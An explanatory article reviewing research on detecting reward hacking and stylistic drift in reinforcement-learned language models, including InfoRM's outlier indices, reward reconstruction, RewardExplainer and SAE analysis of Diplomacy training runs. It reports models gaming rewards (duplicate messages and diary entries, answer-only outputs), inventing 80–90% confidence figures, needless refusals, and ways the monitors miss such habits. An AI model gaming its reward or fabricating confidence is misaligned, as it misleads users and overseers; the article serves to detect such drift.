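Five responses from each group make 20 in all. Someone who read 20 random high-reward responses instead would have an 81% chance of seeing at least one of the good-wishes endings, but would probably take it for ordinary politeness, because only the ratio of 40 makes it suspicious.

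A developer can also compare the model's high-reward responses with its low-reward ones to see what the reward currently favours. This comparison can't detect a habit that already appears in nearly every response. If 97% of all responses end in good wishes, the high-reward and low-reward groups will both be full of them, and only a comparison with the reference model's responses will show the change.

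Embeddings mostly reflect what a text is about, so the groups may follow topics such as cooking, law and software, with the same stylistic tic appearing in all of them. One possible remedy is to subtract from each response's embedding the average embedding of the reference model's answers to the same prompt. The difference should depend less on the subject and more on how the response departs from the reference model's usual answer.

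Few published studies seem to have tested grouping only the highest-reward responses. *Hodoscope* used groups to find cheating on coding tasks. Of the methods for use during reinforcement learning, the most developed one groups all of the trained model's responses, whatever their reward.

### A reward model with a bottleneck

That method comes from Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*. Instead of a general-purpose embedding, it uses a vector from inside a specially built reward model, also called InfoRM. An ordinary reward model computes its score from thousands of internal numbers. InfoRM first squeezes the response into a much shorter vector, the bottleneck, and computes the score from that alone. Training minimises:

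loss = −ln σ(r₁ − r₂) + β × (KL₁ + KL₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, and σ turns their difference into the predicted chance that people prefer the first. The KL terms penalise information about the responses in the two vectors, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Each vector should therefore contain only the information that helps to predict people's preferences. The best results came with 128 numbers in the vector and a β of 0.1.

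Miao and colleagues used the chat model Vicuna-7B as the SFT model, which makes it the reference model here. They trained it by reinforcement learning, once with an ordinary reward model and once with InfoRM. They passed responses from before and after training through InfoRM and plotted the resulting vectors. After training with the ordinary reward model, many responses lay far from all of the SFT model's, and GPT-4 judged most of these outliers to be over-optimized. The pattern held on 16 sets of prompts.

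### The Cluster Separation Index

To track this during training without looking at plots, Miao and colleagues defined the Cluster Separation Index. A program computes it in three steps:

1. Group the trained model's response vectors with DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins points in dense regions and doesn't need the number of groups in advance. Average the vectors in each group to find its centre.
2. For each centre, find the nearest single response from the SFT model and measure the distance dᵢ to it.
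3. Multiply each distance by the number of responses in the group, nᵢ, and add up the results:

CSI = Σ nᵢ × dᵢ

Suppose 1,000 responses form one group whose centre is 0.5 from the nearest SFT response. The index is 1,000 × 0.5, or 500. If 100 of them later form a separate group at a distance of 6, the index rises to 900 × 0.5 + 100 × 6, or 1,050. The index also grows with the number of responses, so a developer should use the same number at every checkpoint.

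In the run with the ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts and stayed high. It stayed much lower in the run with InfoRM. The jump coincided with the appearance of outliers in the plots, but this was almost guaranteed because the index measures how far groups lie from the SFT responses in the same space, so GPT-4's labels are more independent evidence.

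The second step is a serious weakness for finding tics, because reinforcement learning usually strengthens something the model already does occasionally. Suppose one of the SFT model's 1,000 responses ended in a string of good wishes, and 300 of the trained model's do. The centre of the new group may be right beside that one old response, in which case its distance is close to zero and the index barely changes. Comparing the groups' shares, as in the example above, would show a 300-fold increase.

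DBSCAN also leaves isolated points ungrouped and gives them all the same label. The published pseudocode appears to treat these points as one more group. If they lie on opposite sides of the SFT responses, the group's centre can fall among those responses.

Miao and colleagues propose stopping training automatically when the index changes by more than ten times the average of its earlier changes. This rule suits a sudden collapse, but a closing line that spreads by a few percentage points per checkpoint would never trigger it.

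### The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) replaced the groups with a test of each response. The test measures how far a response is from the whole distribution of SFT responses instead of from the nearest SFT response, which largely removes the problem of the single old response.

If s is a response's vector, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the SFT responses' vectors, the squared Mahalanobis distance is:

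d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

This formula measures distance in units of the SFT responses' usual spread in each direction. For example, suppose the vectors have only two numbers, which vary independently with standard deviations of 10 and 1. A response 10 units from the mean in the first direction has a d² of 1, which is unremarkable. A response only 5 units from the mean in the second direction has a d² of 25, because SFT responses are rarely that far from the mean in that direction.

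If the SFT vectors follow a multivariate bell curve, their squared distances d² follow a chi-squared distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of squared independent standard normal variables. This distribution gives a p-value, the chance that an SFT response would lie at least as far out. For vectors of two numbers, the p-value is e^(−d²/2), which is 0.61 for the first response and about 0.000004 for the second. For vectors of 128 numbers, the average d² is 128, and the p-value falls below 0.01 when d² exceeds about 168.

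The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of the trained model's responses with a p-value below 0.01. If the model hasn't drifted, the MOP should be about 1%, because the threshold is set so that 1% of the SFT model's own responses fall beyond it. A developer should then expect about ten outliers in 1,000 responses, give or take three, and thirty would be hard to explain by chance.

In practice, the 1% rate may not hold. Miao and colleagues apply an extra mapping to the vectors that makes hacked responses stand out more. They also discard points that lie too far out, to bring the data closer to a bell curve. If the discarded points are SFT responses, the remaining ones look less spread out than they really are, and more than 1% of new SFT responses will count as outliers. A developer should therefore first compute the MOP on a fresh batch of SFT responses and compare later checkpoints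 with that value, even if it is, say, 3% instead of 1%.

The 2025 experiments covered four models with seven or eight billion parameters and 15 sets of prompts. With an ordinary reward model, the MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Mahalanobis distance clearly separated hacked responses from normal ones, while the two overlapped heavily under straight-line distance. GPT-4 judged the model better when training stopped as the MOP rose than when it continued with a KL penalty.

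Miao and colleagues then subtracted the Mahalanobis distance from the reward during training. On helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the resulting Llama 2 model to one trained with a KL penalty in 57% of comparisons, and preferred the KL-trained model in 13%. A low MOP in such a run is only weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong, because training directly pushes down the distance that the MOP measures.

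### Which changes the outliers reveal

Both studies used GPT-4 to decide which responses were hacked. The 2025 study's instructions to GPT-4 listed severe repetition, needless refusal and content that strays far from the question. The experiments therefore show that InfoRM's outliers match gross failures. The evidence is mainly in plots, so it is hard to tell how many hacked responses weren't outliers.

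Some of the published examples contain tics. Asked about weird Christmas traditions, one model described three and then wished the user well over and over, including "I wish you all the best" twice. Another answered a question about soil for cacti, wished the user happy and healthy plants, and then went on to give instructions for moving a succulent outdoors. Anyone who read either response would notice the problem, and a phrase count would find "I wish you". But when the habit was just starting, an answer might end with only one friendly wish, which would meet none of GPT-4's criteria.

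The method also needs InfoRM. In an ordinary reward model, outliers didn't reliably correspond to hacked responses, and Miao and colleagues conclude that the method works only in InfoRM's bottleneck. A developer can keep an existing reward model for training, as in the run with the jump, but also has to train an InfoRM for monitoring.

The bottleneck could even hide a tic, because it is supposed to discard whatever doesn't help predict people's preferences. If raters don't care whether an answer mentions a gremlin, InfoRM may give nearly the same vector to answers with and without one.

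Counting outliers also misses a mild habit that all responses share. Suppose training shifts every response by half a standard deviation in one of the 128 directions. The MOP rises only from 1% to about 1.05%, too little to notice. Yet with 1,000 responses from each model, the difference between the two averages in that direction is about 11 standard errors. Comparing averages as well would catch the shift and take almost no extra computing.

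The MOP can also miss an increase in a habit that was already common. At most about 1% of SFT responses can be outliers, so a closing line that appears in 10% of them can't make a response an outlier by itself. The line could spread to 30% of responses without changing the MOP.

Neither index shows what kind of change it has detected, so a person has to find out, as with a rise in the KL penalty. Here, though, the program can supply the responses to read. For someone looking for tics, the best use of the method is probably to group the outliers and read a few from each group.

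### Reconstructing the reward from the outputs

Once we find an odd group of responses, we want to know what the reward was favouring. OpenAI could compare its reward signals' scores on the same task, but an outsider usually has only the two models' outputs. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to infer the reward from these outputs in *IR³*.

Because reinforcement learning with a KL penalty makes high-reward responses more likely, responses that the trained model writes much more often than the baseline (here, the SFT model) must have had high rewards. To learn which ones those are, a network reads five responses to the same prompt, one from the trained model and four from the baseline, and gives each a score R. Training teaches it to pick out the trained model's response, using this probability for response i:

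P(i) = exp(Rᵢ) / Σ exp(Rⱼ)

If the trained model's response scores 2 and the others score 0, the probability is 65%, compared with 20% for a random guess. After training on about 50,000 such comparisons, the network's scores serve as the reconstructed reward.

Beigi and colleagues checked this on models trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89. They also trained new models on the reconstructed rewards. GPT-4 preferred the new models to the originals in 46–49% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected if they were equally good.

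The network learns to distinguish the two models' writing, and its score can be called a reward only if we assume the reward caused every difference between them. If a phrase spread for some other reason, the network would still score it highly. That would mislead someone trying to repair the reward model, but it doesn't matter for detecting drift, where any change is of interest.

A sparse autoencoder then splits the score into contributions from individual features, so a reviewer can see which features raised a response's score. This split is possible because the network computes its score as a weighted sum of the numbers in its last hidden layer. Beigi and colleagues flagged features whose average contribution on known hacked responses was positive and more than two standard deviations above normal.

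For a model that had become too wordy, they found 22 such features in four families: elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. For a model that refused too much, they found 19 in three families: stock refusals, hedging and phrases about safety. Scoring responses by these features separated hacked responses from normal ones with an AUC of 0.86–0.91. The AUC for wordiness was 0.88, but a simple rule reached 0.79.

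The method needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of hacked responses, and someone has to recognise the problem before collecting them, although the paper presents these families as found without specifying what to look for. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that needing examples limits the method's use for unexpected habits. A reviewer without examples could instead list the features that contribute most to the score gap between the two models and read the responses where those features are active. That would be close to feature counting, with the features taken from a network trained to detect the differences.

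### Six suspected mechanisms from 50 pairs

A developer who has the reward model can examine it directly. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to read two responses to the same prompt and explain why a reward model scored one higher. Each explanation names a behaviour that an editor could add to or remove from a response, such as restating the question.

A second language model then tests the explanation by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. If the explanation is right, adding the behaviour should raise the score and removing it should lower the score. OpenAI could have used this test to check whether its Nerdy reward favoured the word "goblin" itself. He et al. also trained the explainer on the results to favour explanations that pass the test.

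Even after that training, only 38–48% of explanations passed both tests, depending on the reward model and the explainer. GPT-4o's explanations passed 35–38% of the time. If the edits moved scores up or down at random, about 25% would pass, so a single explanation is only a hypothesis to test.

To look for biases, He and colleagues generated explanations for 50 response pairs scored by one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. They dropped explanations that failed the edits and used GPT-5.5 to help filter and combine the rest into six suspected mechanisms. The paper illustrates them with a question about a model whose accuracy was 68% before an update and should now be about 70%. The plain answer is "You can expect around 70% accuracy."

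| Suspected mechanism | Change to the plain answer |
|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | Repeats the answer in a second sentence |
| Polished prestige style | "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%" |
| Contextual mirroring | Begins by restating the old accuracy and the update |
| Scope broadening | Adds a remark about other metrics |
| Assertive decisiveness | Replaces "can expect" with "should expect" |
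| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | Claims 80–90% confidence in the estimate |

Most of these would be easy to miss in a single answer. The last is more than a stylistic problem, because nothing in the question supports a confidence of 80–90%. A model that learned this habit would give made-up figures that make its answers sound careful.

He and colleagues then retrained the reward model on pairs in which the worse answer showed one of the six habits. Its score on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such tricks, rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised the score from 70.2 to 76.2, so most of the gain came from more data, and targeting the six habits added about 2.5 points.

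RewardExplainer doesn't use a reference model, so a developer can run it before reinforcement learning begins but can't use it to tell whether a trained model has picked up any of the six habits. Counting "should expect" in answers from the trained and reference models would show whether the trained model has picked up that phrase. Contextual mirroring has no fixed wording, so a person or an LLM judge would have to read both models' answers to check for it.

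## Tracking a reinforcement-learning run in the game Diplomacy

Drift is easiest to fix while a model is still training, so it helps to know when each habit appears. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) went through the saved transcripts of two training runs step by step, then tested whether the resulting descriptions of the model's behaviour helped people.

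They trained Qwen3-235B, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to play Diplomacy. In this board game, seven players fight over Europe as it was before the First World War, and a player wins by holding 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that lets language models play the game. Each turn, the players negotiate in ordinary language and then issue their orders simultaneously. Because the negotiations are unscripted, a model's style can drift considerably.

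Each of the two runs lasted 25 training steps, with 128 games per step, for a total of 6,400 games. Only one of the runs improved the model's play. A transcript is about 50,000 tokens long and would take a person roughly two and a half hours to read, so reading every transcript would take about eight working years.

### A reward that pays for messages

The model gained one point for each supply centre it captured and lost one for each it gave up. In every phase, it also got 0.2 points for each centre above its starting number. To encourage negotiation, Yan and colleagues added 0.02 points for each message sent during the phases when armies move. The model lost 0.05 points for each message sent in other phases and 0.1 for each badly formed command.

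Sending 50 extra messages earned the model as much reward as capturing a supply centre, not counting the bonus for holding it. The run also had no KL penalty, so nothing in the reward discouraged the model from moving away from its original style.

Figures published with Good Start Labs' *Diplomacy RL*, a model from a run with the same settings, suggest how much messages contributed to the reward. The model always played France, which starts with three centres. Over the 25 steps, its average reward rose from 2.20 to 7.01, while its average number of centres rose only from 3.93 to 4.87. If it finished with 4.87 centres and had held them since the first of the ten phases, they earned about 5.6 points. Messages were the only other source of points, so they probably contributed at least 1.4 points, the reward for about 70 messages a game. The number of turns per game also rose, from 117 to 221.

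### Correlating features with the training step

Yan and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to tag the transcripts with concepts, much as Jiang and colleagues did for chat answers. A separate model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, read the transcripts, and the SAE split Gemma's activations into about 262,000 features. The main analysis covered 900 games from the successful run, 36 from each step, and counted features only in text the trained model wrote.

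For each feature, a program reduces every game to one number and then measures how closely that number follows the training step. The number can be whether the feature was active at all, or its highest value, average or sum. One of the two measures is Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders. It is 1 if the number always rises with the step and around 0 if there is no trend.

A yes-or-no measure of whether a feature appears in a game can miss changes that a sum would show. If the model uses a royal title five times in every game at the start of training and 50 times in every game at the end, the sum rises tenfold but the yes-or-no measure doesn't change. But sums also rise when games get longer, and the number of turns nearly doubled in the run from Good Start Labs. About 60% of the features in the Diplomacy transcripts rose with training, and longer games may be part of the reason.

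A language model then describes each promising feature and rates from 1 to 5 how much it helps explain the agent's behaviour. The program drops features rated below 3. Using another prompt, a language model groups the remaining features by theme and direction and writes one hypothesis for each group, with typical words as examples. The researchers call these groups meta-features. They added the grouping step because single features were often too narrow to be interesting, even when described correctly.

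The filter is poorly suited to finding stylistic tics. It is instructed to give the lowest rating to features that are "just formatting/punctuation" and a 2 to generic language patterns, so it would probably discard increased use of bold text or a particular connective. About the same share of grouped features passed a later test when the researchers left the filter out, so a reviewer interested in style could skip it.

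### Summarising the transcripts instead

The rival method uses language models to summarise the games. Gemini 2.5 Flash first condenses each transcript to about 10,000 tokens, then condenses the 36 summaries from each training step into one of similar length. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the 50 step summaries, 25 from each run, and proposes hypotheses about how the agent's behaviour changes.

By that point, 1.8 million tokens of play have been compressed to 10,000. A strategy that recurs in many games can still appear in what remains, but a phrase the model has started to overuse probably won't.

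The summaries showed that the model increasingly targeted Germany, took a more aggressive diplomatic tone and made fewer errors with its tools. The SAE features revealed smaller habits in its writing. The model began to write as an emperor, using royal titles and referring to Napoleon. It also switched languages mid-negotiation, divided the map into "my territory" and "your domain", and sometimes produced garbled text.

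Two of the four features in the Napoleon group, those for empire and royal titles, rose sharply at step 13. To check trends like this, Yan and colleagues had a language model list 20 to 50 keywords for each feature, then counted those words in the trained model's messages and notes. The counts rose and fell with the features. A word count could therefore also have detected the imperial style, though a reviewer would have had to recognise that "emperor", "throne" and similar words belonged to the same habit.

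Nothing in the reward was about emperors, but playing France probably made the persona more likely to begin with. Grand threats may have worked on the opponents, or may have appeared in games that went well for other reasons, since an update reinforces everything in a successful game. The study doesn't test these explanations.

### Duplicate messages and duplicate diary entries

One feature that grew during the successful run responded to duplicate messages. This wasn't surprising, because a message earned the bonus whether or not it contained anything new.

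While inspecting these messages by hand, the researchers noticed that the model had also begun to write duplicate entries in its diary, a tool for private notes, even though diary entries earned no reward. A second feature tracked these duplicates and rose closely with the first. A search of the transcripts using simple text patterns confirmed that both kinds of duplicates had become more common.

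A person used the SAE to find the right passages, noticed something in them that the hypothesis hadn't mentioned, and measured it with a simple pattern search. Someone who had accepted the first finding without reading the transcripts would have fixed the message bonus and might never have learned about the diary.

Yan and colleagues interpret the diary entries as reward hacking that spread to a similar action. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about mentions of goblins, which spread to answers that the Nerdy reward had never scored. But the two habits may have risen together because the model became more repetitive in general, or because longer games gave it more chances to repeat itself. Training the same model without the message bonus would help to settle this. If the duplicate diary entries still appeared, the bonus couldn't be the cause.

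A more general count might also have found both habits without an SAE. A program could plot, for each training step, how often an agent gives any tool the same text twice in one game, and no one would have to suspect the diary in particular.

### A difference at step 6

The researchers used the second run to look for early signs of failure. The two runs earned similar rewards until step 9, when the successful run began to earn more. They trained a simple classifier to predict from 20 SAE features which run a game came from. Its AUC was at least 0.8 from step 6 (0.5 is chance) and nearly perfect after step 9.

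A single feature accounted for most of this. The researchers read the passages where it was active and found that it responded to correct use of the command that ends a phase of the game. Only the successful run learned to use this command. In the run from Good Start Labs, 25 steps took 95 hours, so three steps of warning would save about 11 hours of training.

The classifier's score overstates how well it could forecast failure. It was trained on games labelled by run, so it learned to distinguish the two runs, not to recognise failure. Two equally good runs that had picked up different greetings could have produced the same AUC. The useful information came from examining what the feature responded to, because a developer can tell that an agent should know how to end its turn. A developer who thought to count uses of the command for ending a turn at each step would have had the same warning.

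Yan and colleagues made this comparison after both runs had finished, and they leave monitoring ongoing runs to future work. They studied only one game and two runs, so they can't say how often such a signal would raise a false alarm. A developer with only one run would need records from an earlier successful run for comparison.

### Expert ratings and LLM judges

To test the hypotheses, the study had experts rate them, LLM judges use them to tell early text from late text, and people try the same task. The table shows the results. Its last column gives the published accuracy, averaged over the hypotheses from each source.

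| Source of hypotheses | Experts: helpful | Experts: clear | Passed the LLM-judge test | People's average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript summaries | 0.90 | 0.86 | 3 of 14 (21%) | 32% |
| Grouped features | 0.85 | 0.83 | 26 of 29 (90%) | 57% |
| Single features | 0.63 | 0.72 | 9 of 20 (45%) | not tested |

The experts were three people who had built and debugged the training environment. Each read 54 hypotheses, with three examples of each, without knowing which method had produced them. They answered two yes-or-no questions about each hypothesis: whether it was clear enough to apply to new examples, and whether it helped them understand the training and was worth exploring further. The gap between 0.90 for the summaries and 0.85 for the grouped features is small. These scores correspond to about 38 positive ratings out of 42 and 51 out of 60.

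For the second test, a program took one 250-token excerpt from the first five training steps and one from the last five. Three LLM judges decided which came earlier, first without a hypothesis and then with one. A hypothesis passed if it changed significantly more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. The best grouped feature, about the model interrupting its own reasoning with "Wait", raised accuracy by 53 percentage points. The Napoleon hypothesis raised it by 47 points and the one about foreign languages by 34.

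However, the program chose the excerpts in a way that made the test easier. For the Napoleon hypothesis, it picked a late excerpt in which the imperial style was strong and a random early one. A judge that had just read that this style increases would correctly choose the excerpt with Napoleon in it, even if the style had been equally common early in training. The test shows that a judge can recognise the behaviour from its description, but it is much weaker evidence that the behaviour became more common. The correlations and keyword counts show that more directly.

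Yan and colleagues also tried drawing both excerpts at random. The average gain stayed at 8.3 points for the summary hypotheses and fell from 8.0 to 7.0 points for features. This is reassuring, but they report no separate figure for grouped features, and the 90% result comes from the easier version.

The low score for summaries may partly reflect a lack of data. One summary hypothesis, about proposing pacts while secretly planning to attack, raised accuracy by 26.7 points but failed with a p-value of 0.653. With the 50 pairs of excerpts the paper describes, a gain that large would give a p-value of at most about 0.1, so this test must have used far fewer pairs.

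### The study with 32 people

In the third test, 32 volunteers decided which of two excerpts came from later in training. Each person judged five pairs without help, then the same five with a hypothesis for each. The test covered 12 hypotheses from grouped features and six from summaries.

Without a hypothesis, people were right 48% of the time, about what guessing would give. The table shows some of the results with one.

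| Hypothesis | Source | Accuracy | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims territory as "mine" and "yours" more | Grouped features | 100% | +52 |
| Targets Germany more | Summaries | 89% | +41 |
| Plays an emperor more | Grouped features | 83% | +35 |
| Proposes formal non-aggression pacts more | Grouped features | 33% | −15 |
| Uses deception more | Summaries | 25% | −23 |
| Uses foreign languages more | Grouped features | 20% | −28 |
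| Struggles less with submitting orders | Summaries | 0% | −48 |

Seven of the 12 hypotheses from grouped features raised accuracy, compared with one of the six from summaries. Accuracy averaged 48.5% across all 18, so having a hypothesis made almost no difference overall.

The results for individual hypotheses are very uncertain. The volunteers gave 277 answers, or about eight per hypothesis after excluding those given without help. Someone guessing on eight pairs has a 14% chance of getting six or more right and the same chance of getting two or fewer right, so the drop for foreign languages could easily be luck. The perfect score for territorial language is less likely to be luck, although with 18 hypotheses there was about a 7% chance that guessing would produce at least one score of eight out of eight. Each hypothesis also had only five pairs of excerpts, so one misleading pair could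 affect several people's answers.

### Why a helpful-looking hypothesis can mislead

The experts judged whether a hypothesis made sense and was worth pursuing, while the volunteers had to apply it to two short passages. A hypothesis can interest experts and still be hard for volunteers to apply. For example, the deception hypothesis is that the model proposes peace just before it attacks. An expert will find that plausible and interesting. But a 250-token excerpt is about 0.5% of a game, and it may contain only the friendly proposal. A volunteer looking for treachery might take the proposal as honest and choose the other excerpt.

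Comparing pairs of excerpts is also a poor way to test for rare behaviour. In several pairs for the foreign-language hypothesis, neither excerpt contained any foreign language, so even a true hypothesis couldn't help tell them apart. For rare habits, counting works better than either this test or the blind test that Pope and colleagues used.

Missing examples should only reduce accuracy to chance, though, and volunteers seem to have done worse than chance on some hypotheses. The wording may be partly responsible. Three of the 18 hypotheses described something that becomes less common with training, and their accuracies were 0%, 20% and 25%. For these hypotheses, the excerpt that shows the behaviour is more likely to be the earlier one, so a volunteer who remembered the behaviour but overlooked the word "decreases" would confidently pick the wrong excerpt.

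Earlier research on explanations found a similar gap between what people like and what helps them. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), people judged the nutritional content of meals with advice from an AI. They found the AI more helpful and trustworthy when it explained its advice with general rules than when it used examples. But when the advice was wrong, they corrected it more often with the examples. This suggests that a convincing explanation can make people less likely to check the advice.

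Still, sorting excerpts is an artificial task, since reviewers can normally read the full transcript and the volunteers couldn't. The experts never had to show that a hypothesis they liked helped them find anything. Neither study measured whether people find more problems in the same amount of time when they have the hypotheses.

Yan and colleagues also tried using the hypotheses to improve play. They added descriptions of ten behaviours, with three examples of each, to the instructions of a model that hadn't trained on the game. Its average game score rose 14.2%, from 38.20 to 43.65. They describe ten games with the additions and ten without, but their reported t-value of 2.91 fits 20 games of each. With ten of each, it would be about 2.1, which is close to the threshold for statistical significance. The examples came from a trained model's games, so the model may have learned useful moves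 from them regardless of what the descriptions said.

### Formatting changes inside a maths model

In the Diplomacy study, a separate model reads the text, so the method doesn't need access to the trained model's internals. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead applied an SAE to the trained model's own activations. They studied small Qwen2.5 models learning to solve maths problems.

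Du and colleagues trained one SAE on activations from 13 checkpoints together, including the starting model, which is the reference model here. If they had trained a new SAE for every checkpoint, feature 500 at one step would not correspond to feature 500 at the next. With a shared SAE, they could subtract a feature's average activation at the start from its average at the end.

Most of the features that grew were about layout. They responded to paragraph breaks, the starts of new reasoning steps, arithmetic operators and the symbols that mark off LaTeX formulas. Features for connecting text and for the people, objects and units in a problem shrank.

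The reward helps explain this, because an answer earned credit only if it was correct and appeared inside a special tag or box. Du and colleagues measured correctness and formatting separately for their main model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They also tried steering, which means adding the directions of the strengthened features to the starting model's activations as it generated text.

| Model | Correct, in any format | Used the required format | Correct and in the required format |
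|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 9.2% | 5.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 30.8% | 53.3% | 17.5% |
| Before, with steering | 33.3% | 60.0% | 19.2% |

Accuracy more than tripled by the measure used for the reward, but the share of answers that were correct regardless of format barely changed, and the difference is well within the margin of error. Most of the apparent progress in maths came from a change in how the model presented its answers. Steering produced much the same improvement without any training, which is good evidence that these features affect the format rather than just correlate with it.

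Longer training improved the model's maths. After 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate, 40.8% of answers were correct regardless of format, and 98.3% used the required format. The formatting changes came first. About 86% of the total growth in features occurred in the first 50 of the original 600 steps. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, so most of the shift had happened by the first one. A developer who wants to watch such a habit develop would have to save checkpoints more often early in training.

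The same kinds of layout features grew in models with three and seven billion parameters, but removing features gave clear results only in the smallest model. The results also may not apply to a chat model trained on human preferences, because a maths reward with a required format changes a model's formatting unusually directly.

In one heavily trained run, the model learned to write only the tagged answer, so its average response to the training prompts shrank from 205 tokens to nine while the reward stayed high. It still wrote solutions of normal length for problems from two other maths collections, so a reviewer who compared the checkpoints only on new prompts would have missed the change. Anyone who read a few recent rollouts would have seen it immediately.
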